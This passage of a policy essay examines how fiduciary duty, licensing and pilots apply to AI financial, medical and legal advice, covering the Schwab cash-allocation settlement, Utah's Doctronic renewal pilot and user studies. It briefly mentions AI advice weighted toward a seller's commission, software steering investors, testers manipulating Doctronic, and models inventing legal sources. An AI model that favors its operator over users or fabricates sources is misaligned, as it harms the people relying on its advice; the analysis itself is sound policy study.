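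After the department proposed the rule, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%. Sales also became more sensitive to expenses, and insurers made cheaper products relatively more available. Much of this happened before firms could have faced liability under the rule. Its first parts applied from June 2017, and a federal appeals court struck it down in March 2018. Firms were apparently preparing for liability they expected. Under the rule, many brokers who wanted to keep earning commissions would have had to sign contracts that clients could enforce through class actions, which threaten a firm much more than one client's complaint does.

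The rule covered the whole country, so the study could not compare states with and without it, and demand for expensive annuities may have been falling for other reasons. Sales fell by 52%, but harm to customers did not necessarily fall as much. Some customers presumably bought a cheaper annuity, but others may have bought a different product that paid a commission, or nothing at all.

The department tried again under President Biden with a rule covering advice to move savings out of workplace plans. IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice* (2026) reports that the rule failed after the Trump administration stopped defending it in court.

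### Testers who visited advisers

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained testers posing as customers to financial advisers to learn what advisers tell their clients, which sales records don't show. Schoar (2015), in *Middle Class Economics Forum*, a statement for Democrats in the House of Representatives, describes more than 250 visits in the Boston area. Half the testers were in their 30s and half in their early 50s, and all asked how to invest retirement savings held outside an employer's plan.

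The testers presented different portfolios and beliefs. Some wanted to buy whatever had recently gone up, and others kept their savings in their employer's stock. Both are well-known mistakes, but an adviser can profit only from encouraging the first. Other testers already held a diversified portfolio of index funds, which track a whole market at low cost, so a good adviser would have changed little.

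The advisers generally failed to correct the mistakes, and often reinforced those that served their own interests. In half of the visits, they strongly pushed testers toward actively managed funds, which charge higher fees. They encouraged index funds in only 7.5% of visits. They recommended active funds even to testers who already had the low-cost portfolio. When they mentioned fees, they usually played them down.

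Advisers with a fiduciary duty were less likely than those registered only as brokers to move testers out of index funds or reinforce mistaken beliefs, although Schoar gives no figures for the difference. The audit can't establish that the duty caused the difference. Investment advisers commonly charge a percentage of the money they manage, while brokers often earn commissions, and the two jobs may attract different people. The border study is better evidence of causation because it compares brokers with other brokers.

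The statement also discusses two alternatives to a fiduciary duty. Germany required advisers to explain at the start of a session how they were paid. This had no noticeable effect, because an adviser can easily overwhelm the customer with information. The UK banned fund companies from paying the firms that recommend their funds. Schoar worries that such a ban favors advisers who belong to a fund company over independent ones, or leads to other kinds of side payments. She prefers a fiduciary standard that judges whether the advice was sound when the adviser gave it, so that clients can't sue just because the market fell.

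### Whether clients lost access to advice

Opponents of a fiduciary duty for brokers mainly argue that it would leave people with small savings without an adviser. The 16% decline in entry partly supports this argument. But in an earlier draft, Bhattacharya and colleagues found no decrease in the volume of annuities sold, so the remaining firms apparently served most of the customers the missing firms would have served. Volume is an imperfect measure of access, however, because it could stay the same if firms dropped many small accounts while a few rich clients invested more.

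Evidence from the brokerage industry is less favorable. Deloitte surveyed 21 firms for the industry's trade association in 2017, and 53% said they had limited or eliminated brokerage advice on retirement accounts in response to the Labor Department's rule. The firms estimated that this affected about 10 million accounts. They were fighting the rule at the time, and a client who lost a broker might have moved to a fee-based adviser at the same firm. Still, the survey covered access directly, unlike the annuity studies. The duty probably improved the products people bought, and some people probably lost an adviser, but nobody has measured well how many of them went without advice.

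The effect of a fiduciary duty on the supply of AI advice would depend a lot on the provider's size. If compliance costs $1 million a year, a firm with 1,000 clients must recover $1,000 from each, while a service with a million users needs $1 from each. A duty that drives out a small brokerage might barely affect a large AI company, though it could stop a startup from competing with that company.

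### How a robo-adviser owes the duty

Robo-advisers have worked under a fiduciary duty since they appeared. A typical one asks a new client about age, income, goals and tolerance for losses, assigns a portfolio of funds, and trades to keep the portfolio close to its target mix. The firm owes the duty because it advises clients on securities for pay. Registration lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervise the firm, which must describe its services, fees and conflicts of interest in a public document called Form ADV, appoint a chief compliance officer and open its records to examiners.

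In 2016 the securities regulator in Massachusetts doubted that this was enough. It suggested that a fully automated service might be inherently unable to meet a fiduciary's obligations, partly because such services did little to investigate a client's circumstances. In February 2017, however, the SEC's staff issued guidance accepting that an automated service can comply and explaining what the duty requires of it.

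The firm should tell clients that an algorithm manages their accounts, what the algorithm assumes and where it may fail. For example, it might rebalance a portfolio on schedule during a market crash. The firm should also tell clients how much human involvement to expect and when staff might override the software. If another company developed the algorithm, the firm should explain any conflict of interest this creates, such as a discount on software that steers clients into the developer's own funds.

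The guidance also covers the questionnaire, which may be the firm's only source of information about a client. The questions should be clear and gather enough information to support the recommendation. The firm should also have a way to deal with contradictory answers. If a client says she can't afford any losses and then chooses the most aggressive portfolio, the software could warn her or send her answers to an employee. This goes further than the pharmacist's duty to use information already on file, because the adviser has to ask for the information it needs.

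Finally, the firm needs written procedures for testing the code before using it, monitoring its results and supervising any outside developer. The guidance is the staff's interpretation of existing law and carries no penalties of its own, but failures can still be expensive. In 2023 the robo-adviser Betterment agreed to pay $9 million over its automated tax service, which sells investments at a loss to reduce clients' tax bills. Betterment had checked some accounts less often than its disclosures implied, and coding errors had stopped the service from working for some clients. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits. The average loss of roughly $160 per account was too little for any one client to sue over, but a regulator could act for all of them.

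Human advisers who use AI still owe a duty to their clients, just as lawyers who use it do. IBTimes UK cites a 2026 study by the brokerage Charles Schwab in which 63% of independent registered advisers had adopted AI in some form, mostly for work such as taking notes and drafting emails.

### Schwab's cash allocation

Betterment failed mainly in competence and disclosure. Schwab's robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, is a clearer case of a conflict of interest in an automated product. Schwab launched it in March 2015 and charged no advisory fee. Instead, as the law firm Seward & Kissel explains, Schwab kept a fixed percentage of each account in cash and deposited the cash with an affiliated bank. The bank lent the money out at a higher rate than it paid the clients. By 2018 Schwab had made almost $46 million from the difference.

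Each model portfolio held between 6% and 29.4% in cash, and FA Magazine reports that Schwab set these percentages in advance with the bank's earnings in mind. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab instead told clients in its disclosures that the amount of cash came from a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". Schwab's internal analyses showed that under most market conditions, the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk.

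The arrangement worked like a fee. If c is the share of the account in cash, i is the interest the client receives on it, and r is what the client could have earned on that money without making the whole portfolio riskier, the yearly cost as a share of the account is

c × (r − i)

If r is 2.5% and i is 0.5%, a client with a $50,000 account loses $60 a year with 6% of it in cash and $294 with 29.4% in cash. If the bank also lends the money at 2.5%, it earns what she loses, before its own expenses. A larger cash share, c, therefore benefits Schwab at her expense. She can't see the loss on her statement because nobody charged her anything.

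In the budgeting app example, λ was the weight an adviser gave to its commission. Schwab's software didn't need such a term, because people had already given weight to the bank's earnings when they chose c. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said the cash level "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make". The program then applied the chosen c to every account, so an auditor who checked only whether the software followed its instructions would have found nothing wrong.

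In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle, including about $52 million in returned profits and interest and a $135 million penalty. They also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and marketing. In its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures*, Charles Schwab neither admitted nor denied the allegations and said it had dealt with these matters years earlier. The payment was about four times what Schwab had earned from the cash. A company that cared only about money would therefore expect to profit from such a scheme if it thought regulators would catch it less than a quarter of the time.

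ThinkAdvisor (2022) reports that on June 7, six days before the SEC announced its settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action in which clients alleged breach of fiduciary duty.

The SEC charged Schwab with misleading its clients, not with holding too much cash. Schwab might have lawfully kept the same portfolios if it had prominently explained that the cash paid for the service and would usually reduce returns. In this case the duty entitled clients to an honest description of the conflict of interest, but it didn't clearly entitle them to an adviser without one.

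### Whether a chatbot's developer is an investment adviser

Someone can give a general chatbot their answers to the robo-adviser's questionnaire and get a similar portfolio back. Whether the chatbot's developer owes the same fiduciary duty depends on the Investment Advisers Act, which defines an investment adviser as a person or company that, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them.

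Advice on which index funds to hold is about securities, but help with a budget or a mortgage usually isn't, so much of what people call financial advice falls outside the Act no matter who gives it. The Act also requires compensation. In a 1987 release that is still the standard reference, the SEC's staff counted any economic benefit as compensation, even if the client paid no separate fee for the advice. A monthly subscription would probably qualify, but it is less clear that a free plan would.

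The hardest part of the definition to apply is "in the business". Under the 1987 release, a company can be in the business if it gives specific investment advice on more than rare and isolated occasions, even if advice is not its main activity. A popular chatbot may recommend particular funds thousands of times a day, so its developer could meet this test, though it can argue that it sells a general tool, that users choose the subject, and that it never presented the product as an investment adviser. The exclusion for publishers, which the Court applied in *Lowe*, doesn't fit well because the chatbot's answer depends on the user's age and savings.

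IBTimes UK's claim that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini legally owe their users nothing is too strong. A court could find that a developer meets the Act's definition of an investment adviser, and general laws against deceiving consumers apply either way. But developers have a serious argument, based on the Act's text, that they don't meet the definition, so people who rely on a chatbot can't count on the protection they would have with a robo-adviser.

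Regulators have mostly focused on firms they already supervise. The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal 2026 include automated investment tools and the accuracy of what firms say about their AI, but its examiners inspect registered firms. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers, reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Neither policy settles the status of a developer that has never registered.

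The budgeting app would have a much weaker defense than a general chatbot. Recommending funds for a commission is a regular part of its business, so it would probably have to register as an investment adviser or a broker. The developer of the underlying model could still argue that it only supplied software. A user's protection may therefore depend more on which company's product she uses than on what the system tells her.

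### The SEC's withdrawn proposal

In July 2023 the SEC proposed, but did not adopt, a rule that would have required more than disclosure. It covered conflicts of interest in predictive data analytics, meaning technology that predicts or guides how investors behave. A broker or investment adviser would have had to examine each such technology it used with investors, and eliminate or neutralize the effect of any conflict that put the firm's interest ahead of the investors'. Schwab could not have complied just by disclosing a conflict in its Form ADV.

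Two of the five commissioners voted against the proposal, and the industry attacked it as unworkable. Critics objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to cover simple spreadsheet formulas, which was a good objection, but narrower drafting could have met it. They also saw no reason to treat a conflict of interest in software more strictly than the same conflict in a person. That objection is weaker, because a firm can use software to apply a conflict to every customer at once and adjust it to what each one responds to. Later experiments have tested how well AI systems can steer people in this way.

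The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. It would have applied only to brokers and investment advisers, so it would not have settled whether general chatbots should be held to fiduciary standards.

### The UK's consumer duty and targeted support

The UK has moved toward a general obligation on financial firms. It banned most commissions on retail investment advice at the end of 2012. Since July 2023, a rule called the Consumer Duty has required firms authorized by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also check whether their products offer fair value and whether customers understand what they are told.

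The FCA does not regard the Consumer Duty as a fiduciary duty. A firm may pursue its own profit and doesn't have to put each customer first. But the duty covers banks and insurers that sell products without giving advice, and a firm can't satisfy it with disclosure alone if it can foresee that customers will be harmed. An undisclosed cash allocation like Schwab's would raise obvious questions about fair value.

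Customers can't sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty itself, but they can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to pay compensation. For small losses, this is probably more useful than a right to sue.

Since April 2026 the UK has also allowed a service called targeted support, which falls between general information and full personal advice. Only about 9% of UK adults get regulated financial advice in a year. Firms had been reluctant to make specific suggestions to the rest, because a recommendation tailored to one person brings all the obligations of full advice. Under targeted support, an authorized firm groups customers by shared characteristics and prepares a suitable suggestion for each group. For example, it might suggest a type of diversified fund to people who have large cash savings, no expensive debts and no need for the money soon. The firm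 doesn't have to assess a customer's whole financial position, but it must make clear that the suggestion is for people with similar characteristics.

The arrangement accepts less thorough advice so that more people get some. Americans argued over the same trade-off in the Labor Department's rule. A language model does not fit the arrangement easily, because its main attraction is that it adapts to whatever the user mentions. A firm that let a chatbot do so freely could slip from targeted support into personal advice. To stay within the rules, the firm would have to limit the system to sorting customers into groups and explaining suggestions the firm had approved in advance.

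The UK has a gap too, because the Consumer Duty binds only authorized firms. Giving regulated investment advice as a business without authorization is a criminal offense, but it is unclear when a general chatbot's answer counts as regulated advice. A bank that builds targeted support on another company's model must answer to the FCA and the ombudsman for what the system suggests, while the model's developer normally answers only to the bank, under their contract.

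## What licensing does, and the pilots that authorize AI to practice

The UK authorizes financial firms, while doctors and lawyers mostly hold licenses as individuals. Unlike a lawsuit, both kinds of permission can protect people who would never notice bad advice. They also keep some providers out of the market, and clients who can't afford the remaining ones may get no advice.

### Quality, price and supply

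The best evidence that licensing saves lives comes from midwifery in the early twentieth century. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared US states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. Many midwives then had little formal training, so even a modest requirement could make a difference.

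The benefit of demanding more of people who are already well trained is less clear. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier et al., 2016) studied nurse practitioners, who have advanced training but no medical degree. Where state law let only physicians prescribe controlled drugs, a child's routine checkup cost 3% to 16% more, with no measurable difference in infant mortality or malpractice premiums. But infant deaths are rare and have many causes, so they are a poor measure of checkup quality.

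*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) provides a more direct measure by comparing physicians and nurse practitioners in emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Which one a patient saw depended partly on who was on duty. Nurse practitioners kept patients 11% longer, and their patients had 20% more preventable hospitalizations over the next 30 days, so the physicians' extra training apparently mattered. Yet a randomly chosen nurse practitioner did better than a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time. Regulators rely on degrees and examinations because they can't watch every applicant treat thousands of patients, but they could come close to doing that with an AI system.

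Licensing also limits supply. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?*, compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of state borders and found that licensing an occupation reduced the number of people working in it by 17% to 27%.

In 2020 Utah's supreme court opened a regulatory sandbox, a program in which a regulator suspends some rules for approved companies and monitors the results. These companies may use non-lawyers or software for legal work, including advice, that would otherwise be unauthorized practice. The court's regulators look for clients who got the wrong legal result, failed to use a right they had, or bought a service they didn't need. They have reported fewer than one complaint of harm per thousand services.

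Frequent obvious failures would probably have produced more complaints than that, but complaints can miss a lot of harm. If only 2% of harmed clients complained, about the rate at which negligently injured patients sue, one complaint per 5,000 services would mean that one service in 100 was harmful. The true rate of harm is probably lower, because complaining is easier than suing. The complaint rate also means little without a comparable figure for licensed lawyers.

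### The parts of a license, applied to a model

A professional license combines several requirements, and most of them would work differently for a model that runs in many copies and changes every few months.

An examination tests a small sample of what a doctor needs to know. It is informative because people who can answer the questions have usually spent years learning the rest. A model may have seen the published questions in training, or may answer them well and still miss something that a medical student would notice in a real patient. However, an examiner can test a model on 50,000 simulated patients in a week, including emergencies too rare to appear in a human's examination. The examiner would have to test the finished product, because a deployer can change how a model behaves by rewriting its instructions or connecting it to a different database.

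New doctors then practice under supervision. For a model, all the supervised copies contribute to one record, so evidence builds up quickly. There is a simple way to judge how much evidence is enough. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

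p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 250 cases without a serious error, the true serious-error rate could still be about 1.2%. After 1,250, it could be 0.24%, or 240 serious errors per 100,000 cases. The calculation assumes that later cases resemble the supervised ones and that the model stays the same. Strictly speaking, the case count restarts at zero if the developer replaces the model.

Limits on scope are easier to enforce in software than in people. A nurse can exceed her scope of practice without being noticed, but a system can be built with no means of sending an opioid prescription. This works much less well for advice than for actions such as prescribing, because a chatbot licensed to discuss headaches but not strokes would have to determine which of the two the user has.

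States require doctors to take courses because their knowledge goes out of date. A model is more likely to change too often than too seldom, and a new version can get worse at something the regulator tested in the old one. Supervising another 250 patients for each version would be expensive, though rerunning an automated examination would not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already lets the maker of an AI device describe in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new review. A licensing board could use the same approach.

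Discipline could be faster and more precise than it is for doctors. A board could withdraw permission for one drug, require the company to return to an earlier version, or bring back physician review. Suspending the license would stop every copy at once, which would protect patients from a fault shared by all the copies but also cut off everyone who depended on the system. The company would know that a board might hesitate to suspend a service that a million people use to get their blood pressure pills.

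### Proposals to license clinical AI

Some states have banned AI therapy, and others are considering licenses for AI that treats patients. The Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, has written a bill for states to copy. Its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would create a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice to issue three classes of license, with rules that depend on how autonomous the system is and how serious the conditions it treats are. Iowa and Idaho legislators introduced versions in March 2026, and BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) and *ID H0945* (2026) list both as in committee. Under the Iowa bill, the license holder would be a company or other legal entity that could be fined. The Idaho bill has a section on "patient loyalty", which suggests that a license could also carry fiduciary obligations.

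The model bill would require a two-thirds vote for any board rule that restricts what AI may do or limits entry to the market. *House Bill 945* (Miller, 2026) describes an 11-member board for Idaho, where such a rule would need eight votes. The Cicero Institute wants to stop boards from protecting human practitioners' incomes, which is a reasonable concern. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court let federal antitrust enforcers proceed against a board, made up mostly of dentists, that had driven cheaper competitors out of teeth whitening. But the two-thirds rule would also let four members block a safety restriction that the other seven wanted. Requiring an ordinary majority, on a board with few practicing doctors, would address the conflict of interest at less risk to patients.

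Physicians' groups object mainly to the lack of a human check. Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for the Iowa Independent Physician Group, told Iowa Public Radio (2026) that someone trained in health care should serve as a safety check while the models are so new. Miller, writing for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, instead opposes the Idaho bill because it would create another government agency.

A state board would also need standards to apply, and these usually come from the Federation of State Medical Boards. According to the minutes of the Utah Medical Board (2026), the federation's representatives told a meeting in June that its guidance treats AI as a tool that assists a clinician, and that it had written nothing for AI that works autonomously.

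State licensing of AI overlaps with federal device regulation. States license people who practice medicine, while the FDA regulates products that diagnose or treat disease. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's client note, explains that a company with a state's permission may still need the FDA's. The model bill defines clinical AI as a professional service rather than a commercial device, but a state can't remove a product from federal law by renaming it. In 2016 Congress excluded from device regulation some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, as long as the professionals can independently review the basis for the recommendations. That exclusion would be hard to apply to software that sends prescriptions to the pharmacy without a professional seeing them first.

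Two proposals would divide oversight of medical AI between the FDA and the states. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would let an AI system prescribe if a state authorized it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. Utah officials presented a similar idea to their medical board in the state's *Healthcare AI* slides. Under Utah's plan, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would handle enforcement afterward. Dividing oversight this way seems sensible, because the FDA has experience testing products and state officials are better placed to investigate complaints from local patients. But a company would need two permissions, and an update might require both agencies to act.

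### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has allowed several companies to practice without a license. Since 2024 its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI. In January 2026 the startup Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the program the first in the country to let AI take part legally in such decisions. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that this amounts to "giving something that is not human a medical license", according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

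A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Medical Economics (2026), and works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of medications that pharmacies have dispensed.
3. The chatbot asks how well the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medications, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests the patient should have had.
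4. The system either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy, labeled as coming from AI, or passes the case to one of Doctronic's physicians.

The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point. The system may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It covers about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, asthma inhalers, birth control pills and blood thinners.

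Supervision is supposed to decrease in three phases under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Both sides signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

| Phase | Patients | Review by a licensed physician |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
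| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The 250 patients are a total for all 190 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug if spread evenly. Most would probably need one of a few common drugs, so the system could reach phase two before a physician had reviewed its handling of many of the others. The program's terms list agreement with physicians as a benchmark but set no pass mark. Utah was stricter when it approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a requirement of more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

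### The first five months

The state published Doctronic's early results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reported rates of physician agreement differ because there were two rounds of review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that the first reviewer agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, which a second physician then reviewed. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate.

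For every 100 requests, the AI recommended 72 renewals. The first physician accepted about 66 and questioned 6, and the second agreed with the AI on about 4 of those 6. The 91% is the better measure of agreement because the second physician apparently saw only the disputed renewals, and so could raise the score but not lower it. Neither figure would meet the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, though the two pilots cover different drugs and may count agreement differently.

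The sample was also small. If the data covered 250 requests, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and the margin of error on 91% would be about four percentage points either way. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, and they may have been inclined to favor their employer's product. They also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed a problem the AI never asked about.

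When the AI escalated a case, physicians agreed 69% of the time and considered it overly cautious otherwise. The state called such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. An unnecessary escalation wastes some time, but an unsuitable renewal can injure someone. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more, which is one reason to check the system again after every change.

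About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its public page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that there had been no serious safety incidents and that disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found weaknesses, though the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. A physician approved every prescription in this phase, so the absence of incidents is evidence about the AI and the physician together. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

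The state has since started an independent evaluation. Until its findings are available, the results so far show only that the system usually makes the same decision as a physician who has the same information. In its letter to the licensing board, the American College of Physicians asked for more, opposing any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

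### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot after it had begun. In a letter of April 20, 2026, it recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The board argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check whether the dose is still right and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that check may stay on an unsuitable treatment for years.

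The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, that practicing clinicians had examined the plan beforehand, and that the board's role is advisory. The physician review was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but physicians will no longer review every renewal in phase three. The two sides later set up a joint working group.

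The board's argument was partly about information the system lacks. Surescripts records which drugs a patient has received, but not kidney test results or new diagnoses. In a May 6 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's full medical record, but recommended only that the company encourage patients to share it or to have a free video appointment. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is most likely to help. The office also noted that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions with little information themselves.

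That comparison is fair but limited, as the memorandum acknowledges. A pharmacist may know the customer, and a doctor in an emergency department can examine the patient. The pilot also mostly covers chronic illness, where a missing test result matters most. The office described the drug list as excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it proposed laboratory tests for several drugs on the list, including the blood thinner apixaban, and wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. According to the state's later slides, one drug has been removed from the list and the process for certain others is clearer.

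The patient's regular doctor may not know about this. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, though the renewal appears in Surescripts.

### Insurance and responsibility for a bad renewal

According to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice insurance policy covering its AI. Such a policy could give a startup with few assets the means to compensate an injured patient. An insurer also has a reason to examine the system before setting a price. Because it would be insuring one customer with one product, it could adjust the premium to the product's record, which insurers rarely do for individual doctors.

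But liability insurance pays only what the insured company owes. When the state reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in May, it found a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied any doctor-patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. If a court had enforced the cap against a patient with $200,000 in losses, the insurer could have owed as little as $200, regardless of the policy's limit.

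The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and the state later listed changes to the terms among its improvements to the pilot. The state's original agreement preserved patients' right to sue, but this was of limited use while the company was trying to take most of that right away through its terms. The agreement also does not require insurance, so Doctronic bought its policy voluntarily and might drop it. A state that suspends licensing rules could reasonably require both insurance and fair terms from the start.

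The professional discipline that normally backs up a license is mostly missing. A prescription has to carry a prescriber's name, and the state agreed not to take action against a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber of an AI renewal, as long as the clinician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This avoids unfairly punishing clinicians for decisions they never saw, but it also means that no individual's license is at risk when the AI renews a prescription alone. The state can cancel the agreement at any time and for any reason, which is a strong threat to the company and much quicker than revoking a doctor's license.

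That threat may become harder to use as the program grows. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warns of scope creep, in which regulators approve a narrow use and companies then extend it with less scrutiny. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. State officials had asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

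### Garfield, a law firm that runs on AI

England has authorized an AI-based service without suspending its professional rules. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, approved Garfield.Law as a law firm. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its AI drafts a reminder to the debtor, then a formal demand, and then court documents if the debtor still doesn't pay. The first letter costs as little as £2. In disputes this small, a conventional solicitor's fees could easily exceed the debt.

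The system takes each step only after the client approves it. It does not suggest case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. The regulator also asked how the firm would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, planned to check all of its output at first and a sample later, much as Utah plans to do with renewals.

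The main difference from Utah is that named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces. If it sends a client's demand to the wrong person, the client can complain about the firm as they could about any other law firm, and the regulator can discipline the solicitors. The firm must also carry the professional insurance that the regulator requires of all law firms. This required no new license for AI, because the firm holds the authorization and uses the AI in its work.

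This arrangement gives someone with legal training a personal reason to find the system's faults. It may also limit how far such a firm can grow. A solicitor can read 50 letters a day but not 5,000, and once she checks only a sample, she is responsible for letters she has never seen. Regulators would then have to judge her on whether she tested the system properly and responded to the errors she found. Those are reasonable duties, and Utah could impose similar ones on a physician at Doctronic without blaming that person for every bad renewal.

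Garfield's model is harder to apply to a general chatbot. Debt recovery follows a standard procedure, and the firm chose a narrow service that its solicitors understand. A company whose chatbot answers questions about divorce, tax and immigration in dozens of countries would need professionals qualified in each subject and country. It could instead seek authorization for one kind of advice at a time, but users could still ask about the rest.

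## Experiments on the competence and loyalty of AI advice

Regulators in Utah and England have so far relied mainly on professionals to check an AI adviser's output, and those professionals work for the company that sells the adviser. Researchers have tested AI advice more independently. They test competence by giving models cases with known answers, and loyalty by giving them a reason to favor someone other than the user.

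### Medical advice with a patient in the conversation

The strongest test of medical advice is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. Three randomly assigned groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

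When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the people using models. If a third of the people using a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The models alone identified the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

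The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, many users failed to pick it out. The models offered about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so users had to choose among them without medical training. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

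The participants were not really ill, and a frightened patient might describe symptoms more fully or less clearly. The models are also old by now, but they did not lack medical knowledge. A newer model would help users more only if it asked about symptoms that users left out and made its most urgent advice hard to overlook. Only a trial with real users can show whether it does.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives this kind of guidance directly to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* notes that the product's errors may reach patients without a clinician in between, and that recommending too little care is more dangerous than too much. It also cites earlier research in which models recommended less urgent care after a patient mentioned that family or friends had reassured them, a detail that someone hoping nothing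 is wrong may well include.

### Legal and financial advice

Much of the research on legal AI tests it with users who have legal training. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned upper-level law students to do legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers. Both systems improved the students' work. Students using o1-preview also handed in some invented material, while those using Vincent AI handed in about as much invented material as students working without AI.

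However, AI systems that look up sources can still make things up. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers with more than 200 questions. Between 17% and 33% of the answers, depending on the tool, were false or cited a source that did not support them. A lawyer can read the cited case and discard a bad answer. Dela Torre had no training to do this, so results from law students probably overstate how much the same system would help her.

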